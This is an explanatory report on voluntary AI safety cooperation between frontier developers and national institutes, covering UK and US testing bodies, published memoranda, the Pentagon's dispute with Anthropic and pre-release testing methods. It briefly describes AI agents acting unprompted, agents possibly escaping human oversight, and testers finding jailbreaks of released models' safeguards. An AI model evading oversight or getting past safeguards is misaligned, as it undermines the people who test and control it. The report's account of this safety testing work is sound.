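# How AI Companies and Governments Work Together on AI Safety Across Borders

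## The companies, the national institutes and why they cooperate

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI models. Since November 2023, a growing number of governments have set up technical bodies to test these models and study their risks. The companies mostly give these bodies access voluntarily, because few laws require it. The work almost has to cross borders, because a British, French or Japanese official who wants to examine a leading model usually has to ask an American company for access.

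A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. The US government also counts Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the government announced testing agreements with these three companies in May 2026. Governments care about frontier developers because their models can be used for many purposes, including harmful ones. For example, a model that helps a programmer find and fix security holes can also help an intruder exploit them.

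A *national AI institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain founded the first, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The British and American institutes matter most here.

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more than 100 technical staff. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the junior minister Narayan (2026). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee,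 Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better fitted a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The change went beyond the name. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had until then also studied bias and misinformation, and that the government now ruled out work on bias. Meyer suspected that the institute had also dropped the danger of AI escaping human control. But in autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed "alignment" (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and "control" (keeping a model in check even if it does not pursue those aims) among its research areas.

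The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it after the Bletchley summit as the US AI Safety Institute, to devise tests that businesses could run on AI systems before launch. It sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, though FedScoop judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and within two weeks the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term doesn't change what the center tests, because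 the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The United States has most of the frontier AI developers, but its testing body is much smaller than the UK's. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one because it adds half of a $10 million government loan to the US figure. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

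### Terms of the trade

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AISI, for example, measured the hacking skills of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

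A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as a filter that blocks requests for nerve agent recipes.

In *pre-release testing*, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer offers it to the public. The UK AISI did this in 2026 with Mythos and Fable, two powerful models from Anthropic.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody outside the company can use it until certain safeguards work.

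A *memorandum of understanding* is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, and it is usually not legally binding. The UK AISI has one with Google DeepMind on research and another with the US center on sharing research and model testing.

### What each side lacks

Most obviously, governments lack the models themselves. Before release, a model exists only on machines that its developer controls. Officials can sign up as ordinary customers after launch, but by then the public already has access to any dangerous capability, and the customer version's safeguards make it hard to see what the model could do without them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" as one of ten gaps in the British system.

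An institute also cannot avoid the problem by building its own frontier model to study. The US center's annual budget would pay for only a small fraction of one training run. The UK AISI advertises substantial computing resources, but testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

Governments also lack knowledge of how companies train their models, including what data they use, what behaviour they reward and what problems their engineers patch along the way. Developers guard much of this as a trade secret. These details matter to testers because the same refusal can come from a deep change in the model or from a filter added on top, and the two fail in different ways. Institutes fill part of this gap by hiring people who have worked at the companies. The British institute employs senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work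 at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the American institute. But former employees know how a company worked when they left, and in this field that knowledge quickly becomes outdated.

The companies can hire biologists and hackers, but hiring them does not give the companies access to classified files. A developer can check whether its model describes a pathogen accurately, but it cannot easily know which detail a real weapons programme has been missing, or which hacking technique a hostile state is already using. Governments sometimes have this information. The US center develops its tests with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ,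 the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

The evaluations that the US center leads are unclassified, so developers receive, at best, a test written by people who know the classified information, without the information itself. Such a test can still be very useful, because most of the difficulty is in knowing what to look for.

A company also cannot credibly judge itself, because everyone can see its commercial interest in declaring its own new model safe. A government laboratory's finding carries more weight with the public, customers and legislators. In 2026 OpenAI urged policymakers to give the US center more money and support, which suggests that companies value this credibility. But an outside judge is useful only while people believe it is independent, and that belief was weakened in November when ABC News carried an Associated Press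 report that the center's officials now answer informally to a White House office.

Finally, the companies lack a neutral convener. Rivals have good reasons not to show each other where their systems fail, but a government body can hear from each of them and publish advice for all. In October 2026 the US center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training or testing in which AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, do things nobody told them to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) ranges from preparing technical controls to notifying the government. It is hard to picture competitors agreeing on such a text in the same weeks without someone else drafting it.

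The US center may well be neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it openly puts American interests first in its dealings with other countries. Its published mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing US dominance of international standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute is better placed as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. They have a point, but the institute depends on American companies for nearly everything it tests, which limits how far it can risk annoying them.

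### Regulation, procurement and cooperation

News reports regularly blur three different relations between governments and AI companies.

Through regulation, the state compels companies to comply. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. In 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had no choice. The US center is part of the same department but, according to Transformer, played only a peripheral part in the decision.

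In procurement, the state is a customer. A ministry buying a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, for example, can require in the contract that the chatbot give correct answers and keep personal data private. If the product disappoints, the ministry can go to another supplier. This gives the ministry power only over the product it is paying for.

In voluntary safety cooperation, the developer provides access to a model and the institute provides testing and expertise. Either can stop, and the state neither orders the developer to take part nor buys its product. They examine whether the model endangers people in general, including those who will never use a government service.

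The mix-ups are easy to understand. In the week when the British government renamed its institute, it also announced a deal with Anthropic to explore using Claude, the company's AI assistant, in public services. Meyer covered both in one article. But the Claude deal was about what AI could do for the government, and it gave nobody a right to examine Anthropic's next model for dangers. Sometimes the same staff do work on both safety and government purchasing. The US center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to use its safety expertise to help evaluate AI when the government buys it.

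The UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan replied with the general policy, which is to regulate AI at the point of use and through the laws of each sector. That policy suits a hospital's diagnostic software, but it fits poorly with a risk that begins as soon as a model is publicly available.

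The arrangement was tested within months. In a debate carried by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient". The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and said the government had advised British companies on the risks.

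Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that it gave the institute access to more than 30 models quickly and without legislation. The Trump administration presents the approach as a strength. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) describes the vice president praising a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But testers also need someone to act when the results are bad, and here the two countries are in the same position. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US center. Access itself depends on goodwill, which governments as well as companies can undermine. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from British testers.

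Pressure for firmer oversight has grown in Britain. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever in the world they are. This power would replace some of the cooperation between the government and the companies with regulation.

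### Main dates

- November 2023: Bletchley Park summit; Britain founds the AI Safety Institute.
- November 2024: the international network of national institutes first meets, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
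- September 2026: dispute over British access to new American models; Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", which leads to the name CAISSI.
- November 2026: the Commons committee publishes its list of gaps in British AI safety law.
- December 2026: US agencies still use "AI" and "Super Intelligence" side by side.

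## What the agreements say and how they differ from commercial contracts

Britain and Australia publish their memoranda with AI companies in full. Japan publishes a short summary of each one, the United States issues press releases, and Singapore and Microsoft released a joint statement. Because testing is voluntary, these texts are the closest thing to a public record of what the companies have agreed to do. The full texts are a page or two each and mostly cover matters other than safety.

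### Britain's three memoranda

The longest agreement is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). The technology secretary signed it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the other party is Google LLC, an American company based in Mountain View, California.

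For public services, Google will "explore" an offer to government departments based on its Gemini models, and will try to build a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum. For science, British researchers will get priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, for work on DNA, and WeatherNext, for weather forecasts. For safety, Google DeepMind agrees to exchange technical information with the UK AISI about what frontier models can do, signs that progress is accelerating, economic effects and new security risks. It will also do joint research with the institute and give it "priority technical access to its frontier models".

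The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such promise, and neither do the Australian ones with Anthropic and Microsoft. The text that does contain it leaves "priority" undefined. The word could mean access before the public gets the model, access ahead of other testers, or a quicker answer to requests. The text also sets no minimum time for testing and does not specify whether the institute gets a version without safeguards.

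Under its closing terms, the memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, commits neither side to spend money, and runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. It has no clause on publishing results, on who owns what the joint research produces, or on leaving early, though either side can leave because the text is not binding. It also lacks terms on trade secrets, which a developer would surely want before showing outsiders an unreleased model. Those terms are probably in a separate contract. The memorandum allows for other "binding agreements", and *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the UK AISI was already testing models from Google DeepMind and other companies under voluntary agreements.

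The two earlier memoranda are less substantial. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, is mainly about helping citizens find government information and services online. Only one bullet point mentions the UK AISI, on continuing its research with Anthropic into capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is looser still. It has longer sections on AI in public services and on infrastructure, followed by one on "technical information exchange", which "may include" a new information-sharing programme and safety research. Neither memorandum mentions access to models or has an end date.

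Yet the UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, so the memoranda are a poor guide to what testers actually receive. They record a political relationship between a ministry and a company, while the working arrangements for testing are made elsewhere.

### Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The published text (Australian Government, 2026) puts safety before the economic clauses, the reverse of the British order. The main safety clause has no verb and does not specify who will do what. It contains only the phrase "Technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions" and a statement of purpose. Under a second clause, Anthropic will explore working with Australian universities, including on AI safety research.

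Anthropic described the deal in broader terms. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that the company said it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The word "evaluation" does not occur in the memorandum, but a reader who saw only the news coverage would think Australia had secured testing rights. The two sides may have agreed on more in private, or the company's announcement may have gone beyond what they agreed.

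Three weeks later the Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Microsoft that lists more specific research topics. They include methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the ways people come to rely too much on companion chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them. This memorandum does not provide for model access either.

Japan's agreements are about methods. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, and its summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of their models. An agreement with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026. According to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the parties agree to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. Neither summary mentions testing a model.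 South Korea's science ministry went further in its 2026 memorandum with Anthropic. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) lists plans to assess model safety and misuse in Korean and to red-team AI agents, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses.

Singapore's agreement with Microsoft makes access to frontier models a research topic in itself. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, signed it on 12 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. According to TechNode Global, IMDA and Microsoft will study AI agents, build evaluation methods that work across languages, and exchange research findings. They will also write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier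 models for purposes such as safety testing. Half of the paper will cover what these users need, and the other half what model suppliers have to consider.

Microsoft is an odd partner for this, since it doesn't make the models that worried Singapore. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports IMDA's explanation that Microsoft has its own model and sells access to others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud platform. This gives Microsoft experience in controlling who can use which models, but doesn't clearly give it the right to show Singapore another company's unreleased model.

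### The American agreements

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Under each, the center was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The center and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

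By May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives details that no other government has put in writing. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

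These are press releases, and the center may have described only the flattering clauses. The releases do not show whether the agreements are binding, how a company can withdraw, or who approves publication.

| | UK and Google DeepMind | Australia and Anthropic | Singapore and Microsoft | US center and five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full text | Full text | Joint statement | Announcements |
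| Legal force | Not binding | No legal effect | Not public | Not public |
| Money | No financial commitments | No clause | Not public | Not public |
| Model access | "Priority technical access" for the UK AISI | No clause | White paper on how to arrange it | Before and after release, often with fewer safeguards |
| Research topics | Safety, security, resilience of society | Capabilities and risks; work with universities | Agents, multilingual safety, test methods | Testing methods, risk reduction, national security |
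| Information exchange | Capabilities, pace of progress, economic effects, security risks | Capabilities and risks; data on AI's economic effects | Best practices, governance, findings | Test feedback to companies; information for government |
| Publication of results | No clause | No clause | Joint white paper planned | Not public |
| Intellectual property | No clause | No clause | Not public | Not public |
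| Commercial aims | Public services, schools, science tools | Data centres, start-ups, public service use | None in the statement | None in the announcements |
| How a party leaves | Ends after 36 months; no exit clause | No end date or exit clause | Not public | Not public |

The governments' terms differ most on access. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has the firmest terms. Australia, which offers land, energy and a market, has no access clause.

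### A government purchase for comparison

In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) says they were meant to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI. The awards to Anthropic and OpenAI were "other transaction agreements", which let the Pentagon pay for experimental work outside most of the ordinary purchasing rules.

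The clearest difference between a commercial contract and a safety memorandum is payment. The Pentagon's award notice to OpenAI, reproduced by HigherGov, lists a value of $200 million. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 of that at signing, or about 1%, so the full figure was mostly a ceiling. The Pentagon is still legally obliged to pay the amount it committed, whereas the British government and Google DeepMind commit no money to each other.

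The Pentagon also gets a product. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI was to build prototypes for both office work and combat operations, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. Anthropic described its task as building working prototypes and fine-tuning them (training an existing model further) on Pentagon data. In the British, Australian and Japanese documents, the parties exchange, explore and collaborate, but nobody has to deliver anything specific by a set date.

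A US agency has remedies if a purchase goes wrong. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) explains that under the standard defence purchasing rules, a supplier in a dispute must keep working until the dispute is over. Trope's example is Project Maven, in which Google classified objects in drone footage for the Pentagon. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Google finished it and declined to seek another, and Trope thinks the company probably had no right to stop earlier. The 2025 awards may not include that duty, because they are other transaction agreements, which need not follow the standard rules. By contrast, a developer could decline the UK AISI's next test, and the British government would have no breach of contract to sue over.

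Government purchasing also has settled rules on confidentiality. Officials assess each supplier in writing at least once a year, and other agencies consult the assessments before they award new work. Trope notes that the public cannot get these assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. A company can therefore perform badly for the government without its private customers finding out. The memoranda contain no equivalent rules for test results, which greatly affects what the public learns about dangerous models.

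The intellectual property rights a government body seeks depend on what it wants to do with the model. The Pentagon tries to obtain the rights to install, operate and maintain what it buys, to train people on it, and ideally to upgrade it. It learned to do this after missing technical data limited its options for keeping aircraft such as the C-17 and the F-22 in service. A testing institute doesn't have to maintain what it tests, so it mainly needs to keep ownership of its own tests and the freedom to write about the results. None of the British or Australian texts secures either.

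The last difference is whose interest the supplier serves. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and loosened its rules for them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The monitoring software in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. When the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

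All of that is good customer service. But a tester works for the public at large and is there to examine the same model's refusals, so finding a prompt that breaks them may count as success.

### Where safety and business share a document

The British and Australian governments have written clauses to keep their cooperation with AI companies separate from their purchasing. Under Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in future competitions for government work, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in a later purchase. The Australian clause is broader, ruling out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and "regulatory decisions".

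These clauses mainly protect rival bidders, who might fear that Google or Anthropic has an unfair advantage. None of them protects the tester's independence. The British text doesn't promise that the UK AISI will examine Gemini as strictly as it would have without the partnership, or that officials who negotiate investment will stay away from test results. The Australian wording might cover some of this if a decision based on a safety test counts as regulatory, but only once Australia's institute has something to test.

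The British government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, its main public website, starting with advice for job seekers. Anthropic wrote that the project "builds on" the memorandum of February 2025. The company is therefore a supplier to the parent department of the public body that tests its AI for dangers, and it regards the testing and the supply work as parts of one relationship. This doesn't show that the government broke its promise of fair competition.

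The Australian memorandum that provides for safety research with Microsoft also mentions an A$5 billion investment and continues cooperation under an existing purchasing arrangement between Microsoft and the government. Japan's safety agreement with Anthropic contains no commercial terms, but its signing coincided with the company's expansion there. According to Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office*, chief executive Dario Amodei signed with the Japanese institute on the same trip on which he opened the company's first Asia-Pacific office, met the prime minister and saw customers. Amodei called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". In South Korea, Anthropic signed its memorandum the day after it officially opened its office there.

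Singapore has kept safety and commercial agreements further apart, at least on paper, by using separate documents. IMDA signed the safety agreement with Microsoft. Singapore EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment* describes separate partnerships that the digital development ministry made with Google and OpenAI. Google's is largely about using AI for social problems and training workers.

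### The case for and against mixing them

The main objection to mixed agreements is that a government that wants a company's investment, or its software at a good price, has a reason not to embarrass the company. The sums are large enough to make this a serious concern. In the same year as its memorandum, Google promised to invest £5 billion in Britain. In September 2026, the GSA, the US federal purchasing agency, arranged discounted access to ChatGPT for agencies. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* explained how OpenAI could benefit, since regulators who depend on its tools may be more inclined to favour it. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics had called an earlier British deal with Google "dangerously naive", partly because it could make it harder for politicians to regulate technology firms.

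Kahn asked Google DeepMind whether the UK AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, did not answer directly. He said that the research agreement was "a separate kind of relationship", that no money changed hands, and that the researchers would publish their work. The separation is the relevant point, but nothing in the memorandum enforces it. The absence of payment doesn't settle much, because the worry is about investment and access, which the government gets by other routes.

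Nobody appears to have shown that an institute softened a test for a partner, and the little evidence available suggests otherwise. The UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable while Anthropic had a memorandum with the institute's parent department. The Congressional Research Service also cites a British report that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

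But this evidence addresses only part of the worry. Outsiders would have little evidence that a test was too gentle, because they cannot compare it with the stricter test the institute didn't run. Pressure could also come later, when ministers decide how to respond to a bad result. The British government's mild response to the findings on Mythos and Fable may simply reflect its lack of legal powers, but a government nervous about losing investment would have behaved in much the same way.

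Defenders of wider ties reply that voluntary testing has to offer companies something. A frontier developer's engineers spend time answering an institute's questions, and the developer risks bad news just before a launch. If it also hopes to sell to the country's hospitals or build data centres there, it has a reason to cooperate with the institute. Google DeepMind promised priority access in a document that also created opportunities for it in schools and ministries, which fits this argument, as do the office openings in Tokyo and Seoul.

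Taken together, the agreements give little support to the idea that broader commercial ties bring more access to models. Australia's memoranda range from renewable energy to start-ups but give it no such access. The American announcements describe the best access and mention no investment or public service projects. Britain was already testing models under voluntary agreements before it signed its broad memorandum with Google DeepMind. The US government has other leverage, such as export controls, and the UK AISI has a large technical staff whose findings developers can use. These seem likelier explanations for their access than commercial projects such as a pilot of Gemini in schools. This comparison covers only a handful of documents, several of them known only from summaries, so it can't rule out that business ties help a little.

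Britain has signed similar agreements with three competing companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. As Engadget pointed out, the agreement with OpenAI does not stop the government from taking a better offer on Claude. Having several partners does less to reduce a general reluctance to upset the AI industry.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 one relationship broke down while the other was still active, a rare chance to see whether a government can keep the two separate.

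Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over the terms of a purchase. Anthropic's policy for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without a human decision. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its limits and allow any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

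On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either name it a "supply chain risk" or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which covers goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

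As written, the president's order covered the Commerce Department and therefore the US center, which had been entitled to Anthropic's new models since 2024. It is not publicly known whether the center stopped work. A federal judge paused the order on 26 March, after four weeks, and the GSA (2026) put Anthropic back on its purchasing lists.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. A week later, Reuters's *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026) cited a Politico report that the center was testing how well Mythos could hack. Reuters could not confirm the report. The headline implies that agencies evaded the ban, but the court had already paused it, so the center may have had nothing to evade. The center itself provided firmer evidence in May. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the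 center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. The government was therefore still presenting Anthropic as a testing partner two months after calling the company a danger to national security.

The testing relationship seems to have survived, though there is a gap in the record from late February to late March. It helped that most of the Pentagon's complaints had no bearing on civilian work, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) pointed out. It also helped that the Energy and Treasury departments, which look after the power grid and the financial system, wanted Mythos in order to find weaknesses before attackers did. A developer with a less capable model might have had less support in the government.

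The Commerce Department also clashed with Anthropic in the same months, over export controls on its Mythos and Fable models. Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* treats this dispute as separate from the Pentagon's ban. Officials feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and use them for hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick worked through the problem with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, and the department lifted the controls in late June.

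By September, government officials were publicly disagreeing about Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Lutnick declared Anthropic and the government "in tune together" on a Wednesday, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, posted the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the two statements were contradictory. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and July, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos.

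On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court reasoned partly that the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos in sensitive settings, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage. The government's cooperation with Anthropic was therefore used as evidence in a purchasing dispute. A government lawyer who read that ruling might advise the next administration to end all cooperation at once, including testing, to keep its position consistent.

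A second court upheld a parallel Pentagon designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority in the 2–1 decision of 25 September accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, along with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law was never meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Both rulings still stood after the decision. They give developers conflicting incentives, because limits on what a model will do are among the things a safety institute hopes to find, but the largest buyer in the same government may treat them as a reason to buy from another company.

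## How governments test models before release

Once a developer agrees to share an unreleased model, an institute has days or weeks to study it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of how testers spend that time. Some of it describes how the institute hoped to work in the future, but it is unusually frank about what can go wrong.

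### Getting hold of the model

The developer and the institute first have to agree on which version of the model the institute gets. The UK AISI asks for both the version the public will use, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training and tries to answer everything. The institute also wants to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model.

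A tester who has only the public version of a model can't easily tell whether it is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge to do so. The difference matters because a jailbreak can get around a refusal but can't supply missing knowledge.

The institute also asks for regular meetings with the company's own testers, who know which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model. The institute can also check its results against theirs.

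Companies and governments both have secrets to protect. An unreleased model is valuable, and giving outsiders deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal or tamper with it. The UK AISI therefore uses code names for each company and test, and restricts sensitive information to named groups of staff. It also wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its test questions, because a company that kept them could train later models on them, and the scores would then mean very little.

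Outside reviewers usually have little time to test a model before its release. Some have had more than 20 working days, some less than a week, and some no time at all. The developer may also still be changing the model, so the version it gives reviewers can differ from the one it releases. In 2024 the UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the final one. That would give testers more time, but nobody had worked out how similar the two models would have to be.

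Governments don't always get to test a model before its release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI before releasing it in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A month later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that the White House had withdrawn its request to hold new models back from Britain.

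### Choosing the risks and building the tasks

An institute can't test for everything, so it has to guess which risks are most serious. In 2024 the UK AISI examined whether models could help people carry out chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and how models might affect people, for example by manipulating them. It also examined whether agents might escape human oversight and how strong models' safeguards were. It gave priority to the risks that could do the most harm and the subjects on which governments have special expertise.

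For each risk, staff try to write down how a model's ability would lead to harm. If the worry is an amateur, the test questions should sound like an amateur's, and the institute has suggested taking them from recorded conversations. Staff can't safely ask a model to help with a real catastrophe, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. If they choose these tasks badly, a low score is falsely reassuring. Testing too narrowly can also mislead them, because a model that is poor at one kind of hacking may be good at another.

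In the simplest tests, the model answers questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against notes written by experts. In agent tasks, the model has to do something on a computer. A common type is "capture the flag", in which it must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Software can score this because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

In their joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how an agent test runs. The testing software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reasons about the situation and proposes a command. The software runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps.

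The UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, its own software for handling prompts, tools, conversation and grading. In April 2024 it made Inspect free for anyone to use and modify. It has since added tools for building sandboxes, for searching long transcripts of what an agent did, and for stopping a test when further runs would add little. A company or another government can use Inspect to repeat a test and check the institute's results, provided it also has the questions. The institute keeps many questions private so that they don't end up in a model's training data, which limits how much outsiders can check.

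To save time, the UK AISI does as much as possible before the model arrives. Staff write up the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claim they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review this work. The early draft also makes it harder to change the standard quietly after seeing the results. Once the model arrives, staff still have to adapt the prompts and tools to it.

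### How a test can give the wrong answer

In 2024, the UK AISI planned to start with quick automated tests and investigate further only if the results were notable. The automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff needed to check and write up the results. A surprising score would lead to another week or two of manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards. If a model showed a big jump in ability, specialists would spend several weeks on full red-teaming and perhaps an "uplift" study, which compares people who have the AI with people who have only older tools such as a search engine.

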